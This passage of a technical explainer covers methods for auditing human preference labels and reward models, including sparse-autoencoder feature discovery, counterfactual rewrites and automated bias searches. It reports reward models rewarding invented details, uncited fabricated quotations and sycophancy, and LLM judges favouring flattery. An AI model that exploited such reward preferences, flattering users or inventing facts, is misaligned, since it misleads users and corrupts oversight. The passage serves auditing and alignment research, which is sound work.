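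Picking a rule at random from each cluster can leave a sensible cluster represented by an odd rule. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that the original procedure often produced rules tied to a single conversation, such as one about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general rules and kept the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. On UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings, agreement rose from 71.2% to 73.8%.

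They also tried showing the model three pairs at once, grouped so that the chosen and rejected responses differed in a similar way. Agreement on the UltraFeedback pairs rose to 76.2%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, where the responses differ more subtly, none of the changes made much difference. All versions scored about 61%, only four points above a constitution of irrelevant rules such as preferring cats to dogs. When Findeis and colleagues grouped five pairs at random, agreement rose from 66% to 72% on flipped AlpacaEval but fell from 84% to 69% on the reversed synthetic labels. Showing several pairs makes a shared pattern easier to find, but a random group may not have one, and the model can miss a preference that is visible in only one pair. Using both single pairs and groups, then pooling the candidates, avoids having to choose but takes more compute.

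Auditors can also revise weak hypotheses instead of only filtering them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that the original procedure tends to produce rules so narrow that they almost never apply or so vague that the judge has to decide what they mean. Their version tests each candidate on a small sample, drops the worst, and has a model rewrite the borderline ones after seeing where they succeeded and failed. Across three datasets and six models, the rewritten rules applied more often and were more accurate. But an LLM judge using them reproduced 65.5% of labels, compared with 64.5% using the original rules, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

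Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the constitution. A list that favours both brevity and detail doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict, so the judge has to choose. With the original rules, an LLM judge and a simple majority vote of the rules chose the same response in only 73% of pairs. Agreement between a constitution and the labels therefore depends on both the list and the judge. An auditor can avoid this problem by testing each hypothesis separately, as later tools such as Feedback Forensics do.

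Even with separate testing, the rater still has to interpret each hypothesis. When two different models both considered a rule applicable to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model repeated the task. A hypothesis about "confidence" therefore needs a record of which model applied it and some hand-checked examples of what that model counted as confident.

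## Proposing hypotheses from recurring differences between responses

In Inverse Constitutional AI, the language model sees which response won when it proposes hypotheses, so every hypothesis is tied to a label from the start. WIMHF ("What's In My Human Feedback?"), a method by Movva and colleagues, first describes recurring differences between paired responses without using the labels, then uses a regression to test which differences predict the annotators' choices.

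A sparse autoencoder finds the differences. Researchers had mostly used this tool to study the inner workings of language models. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to train one on text embeddings, using the abstracts of more than 420,000 scientific papers. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, then used the technique to propose hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) built one into a reward model and had GPT-4o describe its features. Those descriptions show what a trained reward model responds to, while WIMHF examines the data before anyone trains a model on it.

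### From two responses to one short list of differences

WIMHF uses an embedding model, as Inverse Constitutional AI does to group similar rules. This one, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair, a program subtracts one vector from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes much of what the responses share. For two answers about a holiday in Rome, most of the information about Italy and travel cancels. The remainder reflects how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly because a quality such as confidence may affect hundreds of the embedding's 1,536 numbers.

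The sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a few active features out of a fixed list. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value z for each of M features and sets most of them to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector from the values that remain:

ê_Δ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a learned direction in the embedding space, each z measures how far the pair differs along that direction, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the network to make ê_Δ as close as possible to e_Δ across the dataset. Since only a few values per pair can be nonzero, the network can approximate e_Δ closely only if its directions match differences that recur in many pairs.

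Movva and colleagues use 32 features, with about four active per pair on average. During training, the network keeps the 4 × B largest values across a batch of B pairs, so a pair that differs in many ways can have six active features and a nearly identical pair only one. The training objective also includes a second reconstruction that uses only the first eight features, so those eight tend to capture broad differences and the other 24 add finer ones.

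### Why 32 features can be enough

Sparse autoencoders that interpret language models often need tens of thousands of features because those models process text about anything. WIMHF can use fewer because it trains a separate autoencoder for each dataset, and two responses to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways.

Movva and colleagues tested this by varying the number of features from 16 to 128 on seven datasets. When they increased it from 32 to 128, the share of features that were both well described and distinct from the others fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, and the extra features did not improve predictions of the labels. However, the total number of distinct features grew, for example from 24 to 72 on Community Alignment.

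An auditor may want those extra features because one that appears in only 1% of pairs could be the bias that matters, even if it hardly changes how well a model predicts labels overall. But more features also mean more duplicates to sort through and a stricter significance threshold for each hypothesis. Some duplicates appear even with 32 features. The list for HH-RLHF includes both "asks for clarification instead of providing substantive info/advice" and "asks for clarification when unclear about the question".

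### Why features carry a sign

In the earlier example about texting a former colleague for a reference, Response A told the user to text her today, and Response B said it depended and suggested an email. The table shows invented values for five of the 32 features; the other 27 are zero. The last column shows the output of a conventional sparse autoencoder, which cannot produce negative values.

| Feature | A − B | B − A | B − A without negative values |
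|---|---|---|---|
| gives a definite answer | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| weighs several options | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| gives a terse reply | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| considers the other person's feelings | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| uses a numbered list | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature's value is positive when the first response shows more of it, negative when the second does, and zero when there is no notable difference. Swapping the responses reverses every sign. In the last column, "gives a definite answer" has the same value as "uses a numbered list", even though one response is more definite than the other and neither contains a list. A conventional network needs a second feature to record definiteness in the other response. Movva and colleagues allowed negative values because they found that conventional networks did learn these redundant pairs of features.

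Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, make a similar case for signed features inside language models. One of their features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", where a conventional network would use two features or capture only one of the two. They report that allowing negative values also improved reconstruction across four models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on a small language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. The case for signs is stronger in WIMHF because the order of the responses is random, so every difference can occur in either direction.

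### Putting a feature into words

At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To describe it, a program samples five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values, shows them to GPT-5 with their prompts, and instructs it to name one concise, concrete attribute that Response A has and Response B lacks. If only the B responses mention the environment, the description should be "does not discuss the environment". This is why many descriptions in the results are negative. Annotators who favour "doesn't emphasize tech solutions" are choosing against responses that emphasize technology.

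Five pairs can share an accidental similarity, so the program repeats the process with different samples to get five candidate descriptions. It then scores each candidate on 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. An LLM rater, GPT-5-mini, reads only the description and the pair. It answers +1 if the description fits A more, −1 if it fits B more and 0 if it fits neither. The score is the description's fidelity:

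fidelity(d) = corr(zᵢ, A(r_Aᵢ, r_Bᵢ | d)), over pairs i = 1, …, 300

Here zᵢ is the feature's value on pair i, A(…) is the rater's answer given description d, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Four invented pairs show how the score separates two candidates for the same feature:

| Feature value | Rater on "gives a definite answer" | Rater on "gives a terse reply" |
|---|---|---|
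| +0.8 | +1 | +1 |
| +0.3 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.4 | −1 | +1 |
| −0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| **Fidelity** | **0.98** | **0.34** |

The first description scores best on this check, which adapts an older one for features inside language models. In the older check, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model given only the description predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity.

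WIMHF keeps the best of the five candidates, but drops the feature if that candidate's correlation is not statistically significant. The threshold is p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of features tested. With 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 passes. That correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature's values, so a description can pass while being only weakly related to the feature. Picking the highest of five scores also inflates the chosen description's correlation slightly, by around 0.07 on average if the candidates are equally good. An auditor should therefore report each description's fidelity, and could rescore the chosen description on new pairs.

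A low score may mean that the feature mixes unrelated differences, that the description is poor, or that the rater applied it badly. A description can get a high score and still be too broad, because the feature is nonzero on all 300 pairs tested. For example, if a feature responds only to restaurant recommendations and GPT-5 describes it as "discusses food", the rater's answers could match the feature closely on those pairs, but the test would never include recipes, which fit the description even though the feature is zero on them.

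WIMHF's regression uses the feature's values, not the rater's answers, so if a feature that tracks restaurants is described as being about food, the report would present a preference about restaurants as a preference about food. One remedy is to have a rater apply the description to a fresh random sample of pairs, including pairs where the feature is zero, and repeat the regression with those answers. Movva and colleagues do this when they compare preferences across datasets, because each dataset's network has its own features.

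To check whether the sparse autoencoder was worth the added complexity, they replaced it with two simpler methods and described the results in the same way. One method took the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most. The other used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for the most variation.

| Source of features | Mean fidelity | Descriptions that passed, of 32 | Passed and distinct |
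|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Most variable embedding numbers | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The paper's counts for the sparse autoencoder are inconsistent. Its lists of described features average about 23 per dataset, and the 39.3% figure implies about 13 distinct features, not 18. Even 13 would be more than either alternative produced.

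### What changes when the search ignores the labels

An auditor can run these steps before paying for any labels. If no feature concerns confidence, for example, the auditor has a reason to run the direct check described earlier, which uses an LLM rater.

Ignoring the labels also prevents the annotators' choices from influencing how the hypotheses are worded. Since the network fixes the number of hypotheses in advance, the correction for multiple tests then covers the whole search, but only if the auditor doesn't keep changing the settings until a result appears. The list includes features that annotators turned out not to care about, which Inverse Constitutional AI tends to filter out.

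WIMHF has the disadvantage of needing more data. Findeis and colleagues built constitutions from as few as 65 pairs. With four of 32 features active per pair, the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs, so finding 300 pairs where it is active for the fidelity test takes about 2,400 held-out pairs. For a feature active in 1% of pairs, it takes 30,000. Movva and colleagues report that descriptions pass the test more often on larger datasets, though they did not compare the two methods on small samples.

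WIMHF is also unlikely to find differences that barely change the responses' embeddings, because they give the network almost nothing to learn from. Movva and colleagues doubt that embeddings capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason they set aside questions with objective answers. Training also favours large, common differences because they account for most of the reconstruction error. One flattering sentence at the start of a 400-word response may change its embedding less than a change of topic does. A language model that reads both responses is more likely than WIMHF to detect that sentence.

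Rerunning the method with a different embedding model is a partial check. When Movva and colleagues did this on HH-RLHF, they matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the new run and judged the pairs very similar. However, this procedure gives every feature a match, even when the closest description is not very similar. In one of the five examples they show, a feature about withholding instructions for "harmful or rude" acts was matched to one about brief replies without detail.

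Inverse Constitutional AI and WIMHF tend to find different preferences. Movva and colleagues report that Inverse Constitutional AI produced broad hypotheses, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and missed LMArena voters' preference for headings, lists and bold text. WIMHF found that preference and narrower ones, such as a dislike of luxury recommendations in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues consider the methods complementary, and an auditor with enough data can test the hypotheses from both.

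If the auditor already suspects a particular bias, neither search is necessary. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and that this explains many of the field's disappointing results. An auditor who suspects a preference for confidence can more simply give an LLM rater the word "confident" than hope that one of 32 features matches it.

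### Leaving out the prompt

WIMHF finds features using embeddings of the responses alone, although GPT-5 receives the prompts when it describes a feature. Movva and colleagues suggest that a response often reveals what the user asked for. For instance, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" includes the destination and the budget.

They tested whether prompts would help by predicting labels directly from embeddings. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher predicted probability of A winning to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Responses alone gave an average AUC of 0.717. Adding the prompt text raised it to 0.722, and adding terms for prompt-response interactions raised it to 0.726. The gain from interactions was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674.

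Subtracting one embedding from the other may explain part of this pattern, because it cancels whatever the prompt adds equally to both. The prompt can then help only by changing what a difference between the responses means. Prompts may still matter for some hypotheses, even though the average gain is small. For example, refusing is good when someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and bad when they ask how to cook rice, but a response-only feature for refusal combines the two cases. Agreement with the user is even harder to detect without the user's message, as a later section discusses.

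Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, keep the prompt. They apply a sparse autoencoder to a language model's internal activations, separately for the prompt and each response, and group features that tend to occur together. For each kind of prompt k and group of response features m, they calculate

Δ(k, m) = mean of (chosen − rejected) on m for prompts of kind k − the same mean for all other prompts

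A large positive value suggests that the labels favor m especially when the prompt is of kind k. This can distinguish a preference for refusing unsafe requests from a preference for refusing harmless ones.

To test these hypotheses, Bhalla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the public preference dataset Dolci and measured how its responses changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58% of the variation in the changes. Predictions from a second version of the method, which groups pairs by features of their responses, accounted for 90%. The researchers attribute the gap partly to how rare each kind of prompt was, often only about 0.1% of the data.

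Their method uses the labels to find hypotheses and searches many combinations of prompts and responses. An auditor who uses it loses WIMHF's separation between searching and testing, and must confirm each result on labels the search did not use.

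## Testing whether the named feature itself causes the preference

A regression can show that annotators tended to choose the more confident response, even with length held constant, but not that they chose it because it was confident. As with the headings in the earlier example, the stronger model may simply write more confidently, and annotators may prefer its responses because they give better advice. More controls account only for differences the auditor has thought to measure, and the quality of advice is hard to measure.

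A more direct test uses counterfactual pairs, each made of two versions of one response edited to differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. In the earlier example about asking a former colleague for a reference, the confident response recommended a text and the hedged one suggested an email, so the annotator may have preferred texting. An auditor can instead edit "Yes. Text her today and ask directly" to "You could text her today and ask directly", so that both versions give the same advice. If people prefer the confident version across many such pairs, confidence is the likely reason. For some hypotheses it makes more sense to edit the prompt, for instance by reversing an opinion the user states.

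Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express the difference between the two approaches in terms of a reward model's score R. Let W be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it does not. Comparing responses as they occur in a dataset estimates

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

A causal test estimates the average treatment effect instead:

E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

Here x is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the same response with and without the feature. If negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the first quantity can be large even for a reward model whose scores don't depend on sentiment.

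### Rewriting a response twice

Editing thousands of responses by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to change only one feature, but the model often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever feature it is changing. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

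Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time, back to its original state on the feature, and compare the two rewrites. These invented scores show why it works:

| Version | Confident | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | yes | no | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | no | no | 1.5 |

The first rewrite scores 0.8 points higher than the original, but 0.5 points of that come from the corrected typos. The 0.3-point difference between the two rewrites is the effect of confidence alone.

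Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The rewriter's stray changes must not depend on the direction of the edit, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Edits to confidence may break the first condition, because adding hedges tends to lengthen a text and removing them tends to shorten it. An auditor should therefore compare the lengths of the two versions.

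Adding a feature can also have a different effect from removing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both. An explanation of why a reward model preferred one response to another passes if adding the named feature to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score. GPT-4o's explanations passed only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. About 25% would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random. Some failures may come from poor edits rather than wrong explanations.

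### Asking people again or asking a reward model

The edited pairs have no labels, so the auditor needs to collect some. The most direct way is to ask people. Reliably telling a 60% preference from an even split takes roughly 200 pairs, each judged by a different person. However, the original annotators are rarely available, and new ones may have different tastes.

Showing people two nearly identical responses also makes the edit obvious. Someone swayed by a confident tone in a normal comparison may reject it when it is the only difference on the screen. An auditor can reduce this problem by never showing the two versions together. Half the participants compare the confident version with a third response, and the other half compare the hedged version with that same response. The difference between the two win rates is the effect of confidence.

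The alternative is to train a reward model on the labels and have it score both versions. This is practical for thousands of pairs, and it shows whether a model trained on these labels rewards confidence, which matters to the developer. It is much weaker evidence about the annotators, because a reward model can learn features that merely accompany what they liked. Editing the test responses doesn't solve this, because confidence and good advice are still linked in the data used to train the model.

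Reward models also have preferences that don't come from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Gemma and the other from Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. These tests used one-word answers about values, so they don't show how large the problem is for a feature such as confidence. Wu's experiment suggests the problem can affect style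 too, since a reward model trained on randomly swapped labels still tended to score longer responses higher.

An auditor can check whether a reward model inherited a preference from its base model by training reward models from several base models, along with controls trained on the same pairs with shuffled labels. If the models trained on the real labels score confident responses higher and the controls do not, the preference came from the labels. If a reward model doesn't favor confidence, the annotators still might, because the model may have failed to learn a weak or rare preference.

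### People and reward models on the same edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments and reward model scores for pairs of answers, testing length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness with 100 pairs each. Following the procedure from *RATE*, GPT-4o answered a prompt, rewrote its answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote it again to weaken the feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs, which had technical prompts, and paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the rest. Four reward models, all trained on the public preference dataset Skywork, scored the same pairs.

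People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Both people and reward models tended to favor lists. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% for lists.

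Some of this conflict comes from noise in the human verdicts. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if ties were allowed, as they were here. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, compared with 80.7% for lists and 85.7% for vagueness. For length and sycophancy, the majority verdict on a single pair therefore means little, and even a perfect reward model would often contradict it. The overall percentages are more reliable because errors on individual pairs partly cancel out.

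In the edited pairs, people usually rejected the response with jargon, although responses with jargon had won slightly more often than not (the 54.4% mentioned earlier) in the reward models' training data. Technical vocabulary may have appeared mostly in expert answers there, so it could have predicted wins without causing them.

The edits may also have exaggerated the jargon. One replaced "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which is stranger than most technical writing. The participants who judged the edited pairs were also not the Skywork annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the Skywork labels human, but the collection merges several datasets. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the original annotators were indifferent to jargon, but it does make the 54.4% figure weak evidence that they liked it.

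On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplified small imbalances in the labels. That is plausible, but there was no control trained on other labels, so some of the difference could come from the base models.

### Searching a reward model for biases

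Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) let software propose the features and test them with counterfactual pairs. They audited Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

They measure two quantities for each feature A. R(A) is the average change in the reward model's score when a response gains the feature. J(A) is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. A feature is a bias if

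R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

A feature counts as a bias only if the reward model favours it and the judge disfavours it. Ending answers to coding questions with "Hope this helps!" raised their reward-model scores by about 0.9 points, but the judge showed no preference either way, so the phrase did not count as a bias.

The search begins with twenty handwritten topics, such as medical advice or drafting a workplace email. A language model writes prompts on each topic, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model is then given several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the scores. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores given to this second model, so that the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst, which encourages it to name flaws. They also don't mention reward model biases in the instructions,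 so that it doesn't just list well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, they start with 64 hypotheses per topic.

The search improves these hypotheses over five rounds, somewhat as breeders select plants:

1. A rewriter adds each feature to a sample of responses.
2. The reward model and the judge compare the edited and original versions.
3. The program drops the features that the reward model likes least and the judge likes most, then keeps those with the best combinations of the two measures.
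4. A language model sees how the survivors performed and writes four variations of each.

With 16 survivors in each of the first four rounds, this tests 64 + 4 × 16 × 4 = 320 hypotheses per topic.

The search used only one rewriter, GPT-5-mini, to save money. Wang and colleagues then tested the final candidates on new prompts, with edits by three models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A candidate passed if the pooled results were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge after correction for multiple tests. They then removed duplicates and any features they didn't consider undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

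They tested these on a third set of prompts, requiring significant results for at least two of the three rewriters at p < 0.01. Ten candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. This selection shows the range of results across the three rewriters:

| Added feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| triple spaces between words | political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
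| uncited quotation from a named official | made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| claim to learn continuously | the model's own nature | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| suggestion to see a mental health professional | conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| advice to document observations | conspiracy theories | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% |

Under the rule, a bias can pass the reward model test with one pair of rewriters and the judge test with a different pair, as happened in the last row. Grok's edits did not raise the reward model's score, and the judge slightly preferred Haiku's edits to the originals. Only GPT-5-mini's edits satisfied both halves of the definition, and the search had already selected features that worked with GPT-5-mini. Another confirmed bias, describing the mistakes that get people caught doing something unethical, also satisfied both halves only with GPT-5-mini.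 The other eight did so with at least two rewriters.

### Triple spaces and invented details

The most surprising result was the preference for triple spaces. It began with a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the search to propose hypotheses about errors in the text:

| Generation | Feature | Change in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
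| 2 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 3 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 4 | triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two ideas were wrong, since the reward model penalised both kinds of error. They stayed in the search because the program removes only a fixed share of candidates in each round, and the judge strongly disfavoured these features. A search that dropped every feature that lowered the score would have missed the spacing. Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with shallower ones that tested the same number of hypotheses. The five-round search found the most and the single-round search found the least, but they ran each version only once.

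On the final test, triple spacing raised the score by about 1.2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size gives a response a 77% chance of winning. When the researchers tried the same edit on all twenty topics, however, the score clearly rose in eleven and fell in seven. It rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and fell by 3.68 for workplace emails. The reward model also favoured lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mix of prompts. An auditor who averages over all prompts can miss preferences that depend on topic.

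In the second case, users asked about plausible events that never happened. The search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with an uncited quotation from an official. In one pair, the original response said it couldn't verify whether a newspaper had corrected a poll, and the edited one added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own hypothesis about specific, subtly false details. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 15.6% of pairs. The original hypothesis was correct but too narrow, so it was still worth reading the pairs after the statistical tests.

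The researchers examined the reward model and not the labels it was trained on, so neither case shows what annotators wanted. None of the sampled answers on political topics contained triple spaces. If the training pairs were similar, annotators could not have expressed a preference about spacing, and the model must have acquired it some other way. Invented details are more likely to appear in training pairs, and annotators who don't check facts could well reward them. To find out whether they did, an auditor would have to look for such details in the training pairs or show people edited versions.

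### How far to trust the edits

An edit may change more than the named feature. To limit this, Wang and colleagues told the rewriters to make minimal changes and leave existing mistakes alone, and they steered the search away from features that would require large edits. In their checks, GPT-5-mini found the intended feature in over 91% of edited responses for 16 of the 17 candidates. It also rated at least 95% of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. When a language model was shown only the two versions and asked which feature had changed, its answer was essentially right 93% of the time.

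These checks don't remove the problem. GPT-5-mini still graded its own edits along with the others. To save money, the researchers also compared each edited response with the unedited original instead of rewriting it twice, so any general tidying by the rewriter would count as an effect of the feature. Results for short refusals are hard to interpret for another reason, which is that the edit can make them much longer. In one example, the rewriter took "I can't help with that" from 5 words to 18 by adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. The reward model may have scored the new version higher because of the suggestion, or it may score any longer answer above a bare refusal. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the refusal would help separate these explanations.

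The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues has the same weakness. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific response is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. The reward models strongly favour lists, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists.

Some edits also produce text that a language model would hardly ever write. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, so a preference for triple spaces may never affect the finished model. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that the unusual preferences are worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones will matter during training. They report how often each feature already appeared in their sampled answers, which helps to set priorities. Claims to learn continuously appeared in 10.2% of answers on the relevant topic and uncited quotations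 in 1.6%, so the claims are the more urgent problem for a developer whose model writes similar answers.

Wang and colleagues limited their main search to one reward model because the judge was expensive. Some better-known biases are certainly more widespread. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. A later section covers what the automated search misses, including a test with biases that Wang and colleagues planted.

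The definition of bias also depends on the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues expected any sufficiently capable and well-aligned judge to give similar results. They removed candidates that they did not consider undesirable, and they printed randomly chosen pairs so that readers could check the judge's decisions. But they collected no human votes on the pairs, and some cases are debatable. For example, many people would see nothing wrong with suggesting professional help to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory.

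A more serious problem arises when the judge and the reward model share a fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three LLM judges, all older than the one Wang and colleagues used, to choose between the two responses in each of their edited pairs. These judges preferred the more sycophantic response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. With such a judge, J(A) for flattery would be well above 0.5, so a search using this definition would discard flattery as harmless however strongly the reward model favoured it.

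## Finding labels that reward agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than a response's word count because it depends on what the user said. The sentence "The Sun is white when viewed from space" can agree with one user and contradict another. Agreement also isn't a fault in itself, since a good response will usually agree with a user who is right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore define it as a product of two measurements:

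g(x, y) = 1[the stance in x is false] × A(x, y)

A(x, y) is how strongly response y endorses the stance in prompt x, from 0 to 1. The other factor is 1 if the stance is false and 0 otherwise. The user may only imply the stance, for instance by asking why climate experts lie. This definition leaves out flattery that involves no false claim, such as excessive praise for a dull poem, but it shows that an audit needs to judge separately whether the response agrees with the user and whether the user is right.

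### Four cases

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 pairs in which the user makes a factual claim, one response agrees with it and the other disagrees. These numbers are invented:

| | Pairs | Agreeing response chosen | Disagreeing response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 800 | 640 (80%) | 160 (20%) |
| User is wrong | 200 | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 280 (28%) |

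The 72% in the bottom row is high mostly because users were usually right, not because annotators strongly preferred agreement. When users were wrong, annotators tended to choose the correction.

Agreement still seems to have helped. The correct response won 80% of the time when it agreed with the user and only 60% when it contradicted them. This comparison isolates sycophancy because the response is correct in both cases and only its agreement with the user changes. The log-odds of winning are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If a is the effect of agreement on the log-odds and c is the effect of correctness, then

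a + c = ln(80/20) = 1.39 and a − c = ln(40/60) = −0.41

so a = 0.49 and c = 0.90. Between two equally correct responses, the one that agrees with the user would win about 62% of the time.

The calculation is accurate only if true and false claims are otherwise alike. If users are mostly wrong about obscure subjects, annotators may have chosen some false responses because they didn't know the answer, which would make *a* too high. The auditor can compare claims of similar difficulty, or avoid the problem by using the same claim twice.

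### Reversing the user's opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on math solutions, arguments and poems. They added a sentence to the prompt in which the user claimed to like or dislike the text, or to have written it or not. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the comments were more positive than those given without the added sentence. The assistants consistently gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to like the text and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. For example, one argument correctly stated that the Sun looks white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours. Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, but said it had a "flawed premise" when the user disliked it.

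To test whether annotators reward agreement with the user, an auditor can keep two responses fixed and change only the user's stated opinion, which makes a counterfactual pair of prompts. For example, response A might say that the Sun is white from space and response B that it is yellow. One group of annotators sees a prompt in which the user believes it is white, and another group sees one in which the user believes it is yellow. If A wins 85% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, the user's opinion accounts for the 15-point difference, because the accuracy, length and tone of the responses are the same in both groups.

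The same test works on a reward model R. If the user agrees with A in prompt x₁ and with B in prompt x₂, the auditor calculates

[R(x₁, A) − R(x₁, B)] − [R(x₂, A) − R(x₂, B)]

Any difference in quality between A and B cancels, as long as it doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Half of what remains is the reward for agreeing.

The responses can't mention the user's opinion, because "You're right that it's yellow" makes no sense if the user said it was white. This version of the test therefore misses openly flattering language. It also works only where the user's opinion shouldn't affect the answer. It wouldn't work for restaurant recommendations, for example, because someone who hates spicy food should get a different recommendation from someone who loves it.

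### What a search of the responses alone may miss

WIMHF leaves out the prompt, so it probably misses much of the agreement that a response doesn't state. This is an inference from how the method works, and Movva and colleagues don't report it.

In the earlier question about asking a former colleague for a reference, suppose half the users say they plan to text her and half say they plan to email. Suppose also that annotators choose the response that endorses the user's plan 70% of the time. A response that recommends texting then wins 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% of the time. Annotators would appear to have no preference for the feature "recommends texting", although the labels strongly reward agreement. WIMHF could still find phrases such as "Great idea!", because those appear in the response itself.

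The small average gain from adding prompts, described earlier, is only weak evidence that agreement doesn't matter. If only a few percent of pairs have a user who states an opinion and responses that differ on it, even a strong preference for agreement will hardly change the average.

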